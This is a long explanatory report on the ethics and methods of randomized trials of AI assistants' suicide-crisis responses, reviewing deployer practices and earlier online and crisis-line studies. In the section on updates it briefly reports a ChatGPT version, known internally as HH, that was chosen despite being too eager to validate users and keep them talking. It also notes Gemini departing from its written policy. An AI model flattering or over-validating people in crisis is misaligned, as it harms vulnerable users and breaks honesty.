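# Testing AI crisis responses on real users: ethics and methods

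## What does an assistant do when a user is in crisis, and what would a test compare?

Some people who use general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are thinking about suicide. The company that offers the assistant, its deployer, decides in advance how the assistant should reply to them, whether a panel with phone numbers appears, and whether anyone else gets an alert. Together, these make up the crisis response. Deployers keep revising it, and they mostly judge a revision by grading the assistant's replies, which doesn't show whether users fare better. One way to find out would be to assign users to different responses at random and compare what happens to them. Such a test would resemble both medical trials, which follow rules that protect patients, and the experiments that software companies run daily on headlines and button colours.

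### How many people

The usual figures on how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal crisis come from its maker, OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applies the 0.15% figure to 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people a week.

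The user base has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million users in February 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media, cites OpenAI's claim of over 1 billion by September in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the rate had stayed at 0.15%, that would be 1.5 million people a week. But the rate is a year old, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

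Because these signs are so rare, even a classifier (a small AI model that sorts text into categories) with low error rates can flag many users who don't show them. Suppose it catches 90% of the users who show the signs and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. Out of a million users, 1,500 show the signs, and the classifier flags 1,350 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 998,500, so more than two in five flagged users have shown no such signs. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI describes the same trade-off, saying it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Any test on "users in crisis" is therefore a test on flagged users, some of whom are not in crisis.

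### One flagged conversation

Suppose an adult spends half an hour telling an assistant about losing a job, then writes that their family would be better off without them. The message doesn't mention death or suicide, but clinicians would still take notice, because the belief that one is a burden to others is a known warning sign (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). Their primer, *AI and Suicide Prevention*, compares clinical practice with what AI companies do.

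Software first has to detect signs that a user is in crisis. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, runs a classifier on active conversations that flags possible suicidal thoughts as well as fiction about suicide or self-harm. The assistant's own model may also detect the signs and adjust its reply without a classifier. Distress that builds slowly is harder to detect than a blunt statement. Saltz and Leibowicz report that safeguards tend to weaken over long conversations, and in May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", notes that carry earlier warning signs forward within a conversation and into later ones.

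The assistant then writes a reply. Its content depends on how the company trained the model and, in Claude's case, on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI also moves sensitive conversations from some of its models to others that it considers safer, so a different model may answer the user. Replies vary a lot between companies. One sample that Saltz and Leibowicz collected in early 2026 was a bare refusal with a link to a suicide-prevention association. Another expressed sympathy, listed several crisis lines (phone, text or chat services with trained responders) and suggested people the user might turn to. The refusal is close to what the field calls a hard stop, in which the assistant ends the exchange and gives a number. The opposite is a warm handoff, in which whoever is helping stays with the person until someone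 better placed has taken over. Saltz and Leibowicz doubt that a hard stop is adequate support, and they ask whether a chatbot is capable of a warm handoff at all.

A banner may appear alongside the reply. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from the separate detection system, not the model that writes the reply, and once shown, it does not reappear for about two hours. Its crisis lines come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of such services in more than 170 countries. The main crisis line in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

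Claude's banner may also offer a safety plan, which is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Koko, a nonprofit that builds free mental health tools, hosts the plan on its own site, where a user can finish it in about five minutes without an account. Koko does not see the user's chats, which protects privacy but also prevents it from connecting a finished plan with the conversation that preceded it. Anthropic advises users to make the plan when they feel a little steadier, but the banner usually appears when they are less steady.

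ChatGPT goes further in involving another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature for adults that works only if the user has already named another adult as a contact. That person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no transcript.

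How often this happens is unknown. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found no mention of Trusted Contact when a new user signed up, and found that the voice version did not support it. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no number. Human review may also be a bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

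For teenagers, the alert goes to a parent who has linked accounts, but there is a dispute over how reliably it arrives. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI replied that linking can take hours to take effect and that most of the tests had probably ended by then, according to a Reuters story relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough. Since an alert may not reach anybody even when the system is supposed to send one, a trial would have to record what each user actually received.

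None of these steps involves the police. OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for privacy, according to its *Helping people when they need it most*. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that made such referrals.

### Which companies do what

In March 2026, Partnership on AI, the nonprofit behind the primer, brought together AI companies, clinicians and people who had lived through suicidal crises. Its *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (2026), which followed in June, sorts what companies are trying into six common types of response. They range from crisis-line referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding, in which a distressed person names things they can see, hear and touch.

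Saltz and Leibowicz also divide the work into layers: the model and its training, the product around it (banners, buttons, settings), and the policy that governs review. This division helps in planning a test because a deployer can change a banner alone, but retraining a model alters thousands of replies besides the one under study.

Some companies publish their crisis procedure because the law requires it. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), which covers the assistant Pi, cites a California law on companion chatbots. The table compares this protocol with the larger companies' practices.

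| Deployer | Crisis response | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Supportive reply, grounding exercises, local crisis lines; Trusted Contact for adults who opt in; alerts to linked parents | OpenAI, May 2026; Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Supportive reply that points to human help; banner with ThroughLine's crisis lines and Koko's safety plan | Anthropic, undated |
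| Inflection AI (Pi) | Acknowledges distress, encourages the user to seek support, gives local resources through ThroughLine | Inflection AI, December 2025 |
| Google (Gemini) | Redirects to crisis resources without continuing the conversation | Saltz and Leibowicz, February 2026 |
| xAI (Grok) | Shares crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently | Saltz and Leibowicz, February 2026 |
| Meta (Llama) | Supplies a classifier; developers who build on Llama choose whether to block replies or show banners | Saltz and Leibowicz, February 2026 |
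| DeepSeek | No mention of suicide or self-harm in its terms of use | Saltz and Leibowicz, February 2026 |

Assistants do not always follow their written policies. Google's rules, as the primer summarises them, tell Gemini to stop and redirect. But when Saltz and Leibowicz asked Gemini a question about self-harm that same month, it gave a long, sympathetic answer that listed coping techniques as well as crisis services.

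### How a trial works

Suppose a deployer's assistant currently tells flagged users in the United States, "You can call or text 988 at any time." A designer proposes different wording: "Would you like to talk with someone tonight? People at 988 answer calls and texts at any hour." To compare them, software randomly assigns each flagged user one of the two messages, which that user sees throughout the study.

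This is a randomized trial. Each group is an arm, and the users who still get the current sentence form the control arm. The outcome is what the deployer compares between the arms at the end, such as whether the user taps the number within an hour. When a company runs such a trial on versions of its own product, usually without telling anyone, the industry calls it an A/B test.

Random assignment matters because people in crisis differ in ways that no one has recorded. If only users who write at night, or only those who had updated their app, saw the new sentence, a difference in taps might come from the users rather than the wording. When the groups are large, random assignment spreads such traits roughly evenly between them.

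Suppose 10,000 users are assigned to each wording, and 400 tap the number under the old one and 460 under the new one, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. If the wordings worked equally well, chance would still typically produce a gap of about √(2p(1−p)/n), where p is the overall share who tap (0.043) and n is the number of users assigned to each wording. That is 0.29 points. The observed gap is about twice as large, which by the usual convention is just enough to attribute it to the wording.

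More taps on a crisis line link would not be enough to show that a wording helped anyone. A user may tap and then hang up before a responder answers, or may phone a sister instead of tapping. Taps are a proxy outcome, something easy to count that stands in for what matters. Users flagged by mistake, such as a novelist checking a plot, blur the result further because neither wording is useful to them.

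### Three comparisons that ethics treats differently

The wording trial compares two versions of a standard reply. Everyone gets a referral, and nobody loses a protection they would otherwise have had. A test of whether to give the crisis line before or after a grounding exercise would be similar. Comparisons like these are the easiest to defend, though a small change in wording can still matter to someone in despair.

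A deployer might instead test an addition to its standard reply, for example by showing one arm the usual banner and the other the same banner plus an invitation to make a safety plan. Users in the control arm are no worse off than before the test. The objection is that the deployer presumably thinks the addition helps, and is withholding it from half the people who could use it. An addition can also do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz note that fear of forced hospitalisation keeps many people from disclosing suicidal thoughts, and a new alert to a relative could plausibly have the same effect on some users.

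Removing a safeguard is the hardest case. A deployer could hide the crisis-line banner from a random half of flagged users to learn whether it helps. Nobody can rule out that the banner is useless or puts some people off. But the users who don't see it would go without, for the sake of the study, something the deployer currently gives everyone in their position.

These comparisons can overlap, because the kind of comparison a trial makes depends on what users already get. Before Anthropic added Koko's safety plan to Claude, a trial with and without the plan would have tested an addition. The same trial today would withdraw the plan from some users. People can also disagree about what counts as the standard. Saltz and Leibowicz think cutting off a person in crisis may itself be a harm. On that view, a trial comparing a reply that ends the conversation with one that keeps talking would deny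 the first group a safeguard, rather than test two versions of the same referral.

### Updates without a comparison group

Deployers already change the crisis response for all users at once whenever they replace a model. The differences can be large. In its own tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged the replies of Claude Opus 4.1 appropriate in 56% of scenarios and those of its successor, Opus 4.5, in 86%. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut the rate of replies that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm by 65%. These figures measure compliance, meaning whether the assistant did what its deployer wanted. OpenAI published nothing on how flagged users fared under either version.

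Updates can also make an assistant worse. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts how OpenAI chose a ChatGPT version, known internally as HH, for its good performance metrics, even though the team in charge of tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Such a change affects people in crisis too, whether or not anyone considered them.

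Comparing users before and after an update gives weak evidence of its effect, because the people who write to an assistant in November are not quite the same as those who wrote in July. The Youth AI Safety Institute avoided this problem by running the same prompts on test accounts before and after the August 2026 launch of ChatGPT's teen mode. It found that after the launch, the assistant missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. But these users were simulated, so the method can't show how an update affects real people. To learn that, a deployer would have to keep some users, chosen at random, on the old version for a while, including some in crisis whom it believes the new version would serve better.

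## What did randomized trials on people in crisis online find?

Researchers have already randomly assigned people in crisis online to different responses, though on a far smaller scale than a general-purpose assistant would allow. The closest precedents come from a peer-support app, a Dutch helpline's website, search advertising, and a French team of clinicians on Facebook Messenger. In each trial, all participants could at least find crisis services, and the researchers mostly tested whether something extra would make people more likely to use them.

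There is little evidence that the added support changes what people do. One trial found a modest increase in the share of people who said they had used a crisis service, but a later trial with a cleaner comparison found no difference in what people did next. The trials all tested a fixed text, a web page or a human clinician, not an assistant that composes its own replies, so a deployer can more safely reuse their methods than assume their results apply to its assistant.

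### Answering people's reasons for not calling

In 2017, Koko was a for-profit company with a peer-support app. It now hosts the safety plan that Claude's banner offers. Users of the app anonymously posted short descriptions of their troubles, and other users suggested less bleak ways to see them. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) used the app to test a "barrier reduction intervention", a short text addressing a person's reasons for not contacting a crisis service.

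Between 10 August and 20 September 2017, 39,450 people signed up for Koko. The server gave each new account a random string of letters and numbers and added up their values. Users with an even total went into the control arm, and those with an odd total went into the treatment arm. The company normally used this tool to compare things like colour schemes, and it could assign people only at sign-up, so the researchers had to randomize everyone to study the few who would later be in crisis. The comparison is still fair because both arms saw the same app until a classifier flagged a post, so the assignment could not affect whom it flagged. About three-quarters of the users posted, and the classifier flagged 1,580 of them, 775 in the treatment arm and 805 in the control arm.

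When the classifier was less than 95% confident, three trained moderators judged the post, taking a little over a minute on average. On a test set of more than 10,000 posts, the classifier caught 64% of the crisis posts and correctly left 98% of the others unflagged, and 90% of its flags were right. Crises were probably rarer in the app than in the test set, so a larger share of the flags there would have been false. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the roughly 27,700 posting users who were not in crisis, that would be about 550 false flags, a third of the total. The moderators should have caught some of these.

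Users' answers also suggest that many of the flags were wrong. About 18% of those flagged told Koko that it had misread them, and another 17% said they had been writing about someone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues kept all of them in the trial, reasoning that someone who fears the police may deny being in crisis and that the text was meant to address this kind of fear.

Koko showed users in both arms a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. Control users then went back to the app, while treatment users first had to say how likely they were to try the services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely", and Koko let them skip the extra text because the researchers thought it unethical to add a step before those users could get help.

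The others saw a menu of reasons for holding back. Just over half chose "I just want to chat", and 42.5% said they didn't want anyone to call the police. Some found their thoughts too intense to share (30.7%) or distrusted professionals (19.7%). Tapping a reason opened two or three sentences that acknowledged the concern and corrected any misconception behind it. For example, users worried about the police read that less than 1% of calls to crisis lines lead to a visit from emergency services.

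The menu left out one common reason: people believed they were not really in danger and could manage alone. When Koko had earlier asked users why they ignored its referrals, about 13% of the answers the researchers coded gave this reason. The researchers could not know whether these people were mistaken, and they worried that contradicting them would feel dismissive.

### A gain of nine percentage points, among those who answered

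Five hours after showing the list, Koko asked users whether they had tried any of the services. Only 652 people, or 41.3%, answered, a median of about 11 hours after seeing the list. Of those who answered, 48.9% in the treatment arm and 39.8% in the control arm said yes.

Jaroszewski and colleagues also ran the analysis on all 1,580 flagged users, counting those who did not answer as not having used a service. The table shows their percentages and the counts calculated from them.

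| Whom the analysis includes | Treatment arm: said they used a service | Control arm: said they used a service | Treatment rate ÷ control rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who answered | 159 of 325 (48.9%) | 130 of 327 (39.8%) | 1.23 |
| Everyone flagged | 159 of 775 (20.5%) | 130 of 805 (16.1%) | 1.27 (the paper prints 1.20) |

The printed 1.20 looks like an error, because 20.5% divided by 16.1% is 1.27. The percentages also match the paper's estimate, from the same analysis, that Koko would have to treat about 23 users for one more to use a service. The 95% confidence interval recomputed from the counts is roughly 1.03 to 1.57, so the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to large.

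Counting silent users as non-users could overstate the effect, because it treats silent users in both arms alike and nobody knows whether they were. Among the 928 people who never answered, those in the control arm may have used services as often as the control users who answered, at 39.8%. If the rate among those in the treatment arm was 33%, the effect would disappear. Jaroszewski and colleagues filled in the missing answers statistically and got nearly the same result, but that method relies on information about each user, and they had little. Koko did not collect age, sex or location. Users at high risk were also somewhat less likely to answer, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

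The answers are hard to interpret. The question was "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?", and "try" could mean anything from a glance at a website to a long conversation with a counsellor. Among people who had said they weren't in crisis at all, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up reported using a crisis service, nearly the same rate as everyone else. The researchers think this suggests that some of them really had been in crisis, but it could equally mean that people needed little reason to say yes. Users in the treatment group had an extra reason, since the same chatbot had already asked them whether they would use the services and had tried to persuade those who were reluctant.

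The results also carry less weight because Morris co-founded Koko, which had something to gain from a good result, and because the trial was registered late. The paper discloses Morris's role. The trial's public registry entry, as copied in trials.co's *Brief Online Help-seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention* (2018), first appeared on 14 August 2018, almost eleven months after data collection ended. Registering a trial in advance lets others check that the researchers did not choose the outcome or the analysis after seeing the data, but a late entry does not.

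The effect is plausible despite these problems, most of which the researchers reported themselves. But a deployer that wanted to copy the intervention would be relying on a nine-point difference in what a minority of users said about their own behaviour.

### The text or the question?

Even if the gain is real, the trial can't show what caused it. Unlike control users, treatment users answered a question about their intentions, and the reluctant ones also saw the menu. Asking people whether they will do something can itself make them more likely to do it. Among treatment users who answered the follow-up, 69% of those who had said "very likely" and 43% of the reluctant ones reported using a service. If control users had the same mix of attitudes and the question had no effect, about 32% of reluctant control users would have used a service, and the menu would account for the rise from 32% to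 43%. But nobody asked control users about their intentions, so this is guesswork. Users who opened more of the menu's sections were no more likely to use a service, which doesn't support the menu as the cause, although the numbers were too small to rule out a connection.

A Dutch trial avoided this problem. The website of 113 Suicide Prevention, the national helpline, has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts that around 3,800 people complete every month. About 70% score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the autumn of 2022, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues recruited consenting visitors aged 16 and over for their study, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (2024). They sent people who already expected to contact the helpline straight to its contact details. That left 1,222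 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to seek help.

All participants picked a reason why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. They were then randomly assigned to see either text tailored to that reason (610 people) or the site's usual general advice (612 people). The tailored text consisted of friendly advice, a quotation from someone who had sought help, and quotations from two counsellors. At the end, everyone could click one button to exit or another to reach the helpline. Because both groups had answered the same questions, any difference between them should come from the text.

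The tailored text made no clear difference. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the people given the tailored text chose the helpline, against 35.7% of the others. The odds of choosing the helpline were 0.87 times as high with the tailored text (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). The corresponding figure for the Koko trial is about 1.45, well outside that interval. The results for men and for middle-aged people, whom the team particularly hoped to reach, were similar to those for the whole group.

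People who read the tailored text did say they were more likely to contact the helpline in future than the others did. They averaged 2.78 on a five-point scale and the others 2.55, after nearly identical scores at the start. Van der Burgt and colleagues find this encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the clicks, because the text had just urged its readers to make contact and they may simply have been agreeing with it. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could not find out who got in touch later.

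The Dutch trial held the questions constant and measured an action instead of a recollection, and it found no benefit. This makes it less likely that the text was what worked at Koko. Both results could still be right if people need a few hours to act on such a text, since the Dutch team recorded what people did immediately, while Koko asked about the hours that followed. The Dutch team also took on a harder task. The most common reason in its trial was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", which resembles the belief that Koko had decided not to challenge.

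The questions in the Dutch trial may also have affected people's choices. More than a third of the control arm chose the helpline, even though the team had excluded the people most eager to call. By comparison, fewer than one in ten users of the ordinary self-test go on to the contact page. Naming a reason for not calling, or having to choose between two buttons, may have made people reconsider. Or people who volunteer for a study may be more willing to accept help. The trial had no arm that skipped the questions, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

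Participants dropped out of this trial too. The exercise was supposed to take less than ten minutes, but 450 people closed the page before finishing, 241 in the tailored arm and 209 in the other. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, but some people in distress may have found the longer text too much to read.

The Koko text did even worse in a different setting. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), some of whom had written the original text, adapted it for 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts, who answered six short surveys a day on their phones for two weeks. Whenever someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the tool offered crisis services, asked about reasons for not using them, and responded to those reasons. This happened 221 times,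 to 36 people. They opened and answered the tool 87% of the time, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. The most common reasons they gave were that the services wouldn't help, that they wanted to handle things alone, or that it would take too much time or effort.

This study had no comparison arm, so it doesn't show that the tool had no effect. The threshold was also low, and some of these people may not have needed a crisis line then. But the result is very different from Koko's, where, without any extra text, around four in ten people who answered said they had used a service. This suggests that the figure from one platform is a poor guide to another. The study also shows that engagement, which is what a software company can count most easily, can be high while the behaviour it is meant to encourage doesn't occur at all.

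### Hopelessness ten minutes later

Social networks often show a hotline number to users who search for a word like "suicide". In a later Koko trial, reported in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) tested whether an alternative would do more for hope and help-seeking. They randomized 374 users aged 18 to 25 to receive either a crisis-line number or a safety-planning exercise that took about a minute, and measured hopelessness ten minutes later. Coppersmith and colleagues cite the trial as further evidence that a brief automated exercise can increase the reported use of crisis resources. Koko's experiments eventually caused an outcry over consent.

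This comparison is in some ways closer to a deployer's situation than the 2019 one. Many products show a hotline number by default, and an assistant could offer a one-minute exercise within the conversation. The trial also has a control arm, which most data on quick online help lacks. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the help worked, because people tend to arrive at a low point and might feel somewhat better a few minutes later whatever happens.

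Three of the same researchers, Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022), ran an uncontrolled study of three Koko mini-courses on the social network Tumblr, reported in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*. Each course took five to eight minutes. Two of them measured hopelessness before and after, using four statements that users rated from 1 to 4. Hopelessness fell by more than 0.8 standard deviations of the individual changes, which is conventionally considered a large effect. But only people who reached the end of a course gave a second rating, and between about 25% and 57% of those who started did so. People whom a course annoyed or upset had probably left by then. Without a comparison arm, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the course, how much from the passing of a few minutes, and how much from counting only those who stayed.

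Suicidal distress rises and falls over hours, and ten minutes of relief may help someone at a peak a lot or may make no difference to what happens that night. A trial with a ten-minute outcome can compare immediate comfort, but it can't establish which arm was safer.

Other researchers have randomized small numbers of people to a planning exercise by chat. *A feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* covers 51 adolescents aged 14 to 18 with recent suicidal thoughts, who were randomly assigned to one of three single-session interventions, including a chat-based crisis plan. According to the University of Illinois Chicago, the adolescents found all three acceptable and rated the chat version more appropriate than the control. At follow-up, about 40% no longer reported suicidal thoughts in the past week. With about 17 people per arm, the trial can show whether adolescents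 find the format acceptable, but it can hardly show whether it works better than another.

### Clicks from a search page

Search advertising reaches people earlier, when they search Google, and allows much larger samples. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes two campaigns. The first, in the United States in 2019, showed an ad for the national crisis line to people searching for terms related to suicide. In 16 days, the ad appeared 16,505 times and led to 664 clicks and 101 calls, at about $14 per call.

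Those 101 calls are the most concrete behaviour in any of these studies, because Google Ads logged them and the count didn't rely on self-report. But the campaign had no control arm, and without the advertisement some callers might have used the crisis-line number that Google often shows in a banner above its results. The advertisement could therefore have caused far fewer than 101 calls.

The second campaign, in Australia in March 2022, did include randomization. An ethics board allowed the researchers to proceed without asking for consent. Everyone saw similar advertisements, and those who clicked landed either on a general page or on one tailored to their age group. Both pages offered stories from people who had been suicidal, calming activities and links to support services. The researchers counted a visit as a success if the visitor opened the list of services, clicked a link to call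 one, downloaded a file, or stayed for more than two minutes.

Tailoring the pages did not help. Among people who had searched for signs of distress, such as loneliness or debt, without mentioning suicide, 23.9% of visitors to the general page met one of these criteria, compared with 20.2% of visitors to the tailored pages. For people who had searched in explicitly suicidal terms, the comparison rests on only 118 clicks and is inconclusive. The result surprised the researchers, because people who had lived through suicidal crises had helped design the pages and had expressed clear preferences by age.

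Even this finding is open to doubt. The software was supposed to split visitors evenly, but in the distress group 2,440 clicks led to the general page and 3,093 to the tailored ones. That is a gap of 653, when an even random split of that many clicks would typically produce a gap of about 74. Software companies call this a sample ratio mismatch and treat it as a sign that the assignment has gone wrong. The two arms also had different numbers of advertisement views, although the random split was meant to happen only after a click. Google may have been sending somewhat different people to the two arms from the start, so the pages are not the only possible explanation for the finding.

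Several months later the team ran the Australian campaign again with advertisements that used the word "suicide" or "suicidal". *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) reported that the effect of the wording depended on what people had searched for. Among those whose searches showed distress but did not mention suicide, 2.8% clicked on the explicit advertisement, compared with 5.1% for the earlier one. Among those looking for help with suicidal thoughts, 8.9% clicked on the explicit advertisement, compared with 6.3% for the earlier one. The two versions ran in different seasons, without random assignment, so something other than the wording may have affected the results, but a change of season seems unlikely to have pushed the two groups in opposite directions. If an assistant's flagged users respond in the same way, a trial that reports only the average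 could show no effect from explicit wording even though it draws in some people and puts off others.

### Suicidal thoughts after three months

A French trial is the first of these to make suicidal thinking over a longer period its main outcome. Morgiève, Leloup and colleagues published its protocol, *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation*, in April 2026. Participants are aged 18 to 25, have had suicidal thoughts in the past week and contact a suicide-prevention account on Facebook Messenger. An automated reply directs them to a website, where they read about the study, give consent and complete the first questionnaires.

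Half of them then receive a list of services that matches the severity of their thoughts. The other half hear from a "web clinician", a nurse or psychologist working under a psychiatrist, who assesses the risk, talks with them and gradually encourages them to accept in-person care. Clinicians work limited hours, so someone who writes at night gets the number of the French national helpline and a message from the clinician at the start of the next shift.

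After three months, all participants rate their worst recent suicidal thoughts on five items, including how often the thoughts came, how long they lasted and how hard they were to control. The total runs from 2 to 25. The researchers expect an average of 9.8 in the group with the list and hope for an average two points lower in the group with clinicians. They will also compare suicide attempts and health care use, and check civil registers for deaths.

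The control arm is the most relevant to a deployer because a list of services is roughly what a crisis banner provides. If the clinicians' arm does clearly better, that would indicate how much help a list fails to provide, but it wouldn't show that software could do the clinicians' job. Participants also know which arm they are in, and those who got only a list may feel let down and rate their own condition as worse.

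The trial is slow by software standards. It was funded in November 2018 and began recruiting in October 2022. By December 2025 the team had enrolled 375 people out of a target of 386, and it expects to publish the first results in early 2027. The team planned for 20% of participants to drop out over three months, whereas Koko had lost 59% within hours. To keep people in the study, the team sends its follow-up survey and two reminders through the Messenger thread where they first asked for help, and gives participants a €20 voucher. French research rules required the team to exclude minors, whom Morgiève and colleagues describe as among the people most affected by suicidal thoughts and the heaviest users of social media.

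## How have crisis lines and emergency services studied their own responses?

A crisis line can't make callers read about a study before it helps them, and it can't leave half of them unanswered as a control group. Hospital emergency departments face similar limits. Researchers have studied both, mostly by listening to calls, randomizing which counsellors get training, or comparing hospitals that work in different ways. The strongest results are for people who have just left an emergency department or a jail. For them, a safety plan combined with follow-up phone calls seems to reduce suicide attempts. There is much less evidence on what a counsellor should say during a call, which is closer to what an AI deployer has to decide.

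### Listening to calls

In 2003 and 2004, the psychologist Brian Mishara and his colleagues listened silently to 2,611 calls to 14 crisis centres in an American network. They rated what the counsellor did and how the caller had changed by the end of the call. Mishara and Daigle had used the method earlier in *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, which sorted the responses of 110 volunteers on 617 calls into 20 categories.

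In the larger study, Mishara's team related the counsellors' behaviour to the outcome of 1,431 crisis calls. Calls tended to end better when the counsellor showed empathy and respect, made good contact with the caller, and worked through the problem with them. Active listening, in which the counsellor mainly reflects back what the caller has said, made no clear difference. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that 48.7% of callers seemed less helpless and 40% more hopeful by the end of the calls.

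These links may not be causal. A caller who is already calming down is easier to be warm to and plan with. The listeners also heard both sides of the conversation, so they may have rated the caller's mood more generously when the counsellor was kind.

Silent monitoring is more reliable when it only describes what counsellors do. Every centre in the network was accredited, yet counsellors never asked 723 of the 1,431 callers about suicide. Mishara's team reported in *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007) that the quality of help varied greatly between centres. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, now 988, responded by writing standards for assessing suicide risk, which it expected all its centres to follow by September 2007.

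Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues later designed a form for rating live calls to crisis centres in California. Listeners can fill it in quickly and consistently, and the researchers suggested that centres keep using it for routine checks after the study. The form covers what counsellors did but not how callers fared afterwards, and a deployer's grading of its assistant's replies has the same limit.

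### When the listener hears someone in danger

Mishara's team had not expected to hear people who might be dying while nobody sent help. After two such calls, the researchers went to their ethics committee and proposed a rule for breaking confidentiality. They would alert the local emergency services themselves if the centre had not started a rescue, the caller could be located, and they were convinced that the caller's life was in imminent danger.

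The background paper to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010) reports a final count of 33 calls in which the listeners identified a suicide attempt clearly under way. In six, the centre sent emergency services, and in eight, the caller changed their mind. In nine others, the caller refused help and the counsellor appeared to accept the refusal. In the remaining ten, the counsellor did not try to arrange a rescue or stop the attempt.

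Even experienced listeners found these cases hard to classify. They first counted more than 180 calls as attempts, then kept only the 33 that left no reasonable doubt. A deployer whose staff read conversations for a study would face the same uncertainty and need to decide in advance how sure staff must be before acting.

The Lifeline adopted a policy for callers at imminent risk in 2008. Counsellors must first try to agree with the caller on a way to stay safe, and must choose the least invasive step that will work. If that fails and the caller is still at imminent risk, they must send emergency services, with or without the caller's consent. Centres must also be able to trace calls and have a supervisor available at all hours.

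For *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) asked counsellors working under this policy to fill in a form after every call in which they judged the risk to be imminent. At eight centres, 132 counsellors described 491 calls. They got the caller to cooperate in some safety step on 76.4% of the calls and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 24.6%. On 39.1%, they thought the risk had fallen enough that no rescue was needed. The figures rely on the counsellors' own accounts and their individual understandings of "imminent", so they describe practice but don't show which step was safer.

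Emergency services did not see or transport nearly a third of the callers for whom one New York crisis centre had requested a rescue. Not all crisis lines accept a duty to rescue. Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* explains that its operators call emergency services for a caller in danger only if the caller asks them to.

### Randomizing the training

Madelyn Gould, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, ran a randomized trial without assigning callers to groups. The Lifeline was about to introduce a course for counsellors called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST). All 17 centres in the trial would get the course, in random order. Centres still waiting served as the control group for those whose counsellors had already taken it.

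In 2008 and 2009, listeners monitored 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people without knowing which counsellors had taken the ASIST course. Callers who spoke to ASIST-trained counsellors were more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal and less overwhelmed by the end of the call, according to the abstract of the 2013 paper, which the State of Oregon (2013) circulated.

It is less clear how the course achieved this, because the listeners could detect little of its teaching in the counsellors' calls. *ASIST’s Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, reports that the trained counsellors assessed suicide risk no more fully than the others, showed no more empathy and were no better at building rapport. The course may have changed something the rating form did not capture, such as confidence or timing. The trial is therefore better evidence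 for offering the course than for any particular thing a counsellor might say, which limits its use to a deployer writing a system prompt.

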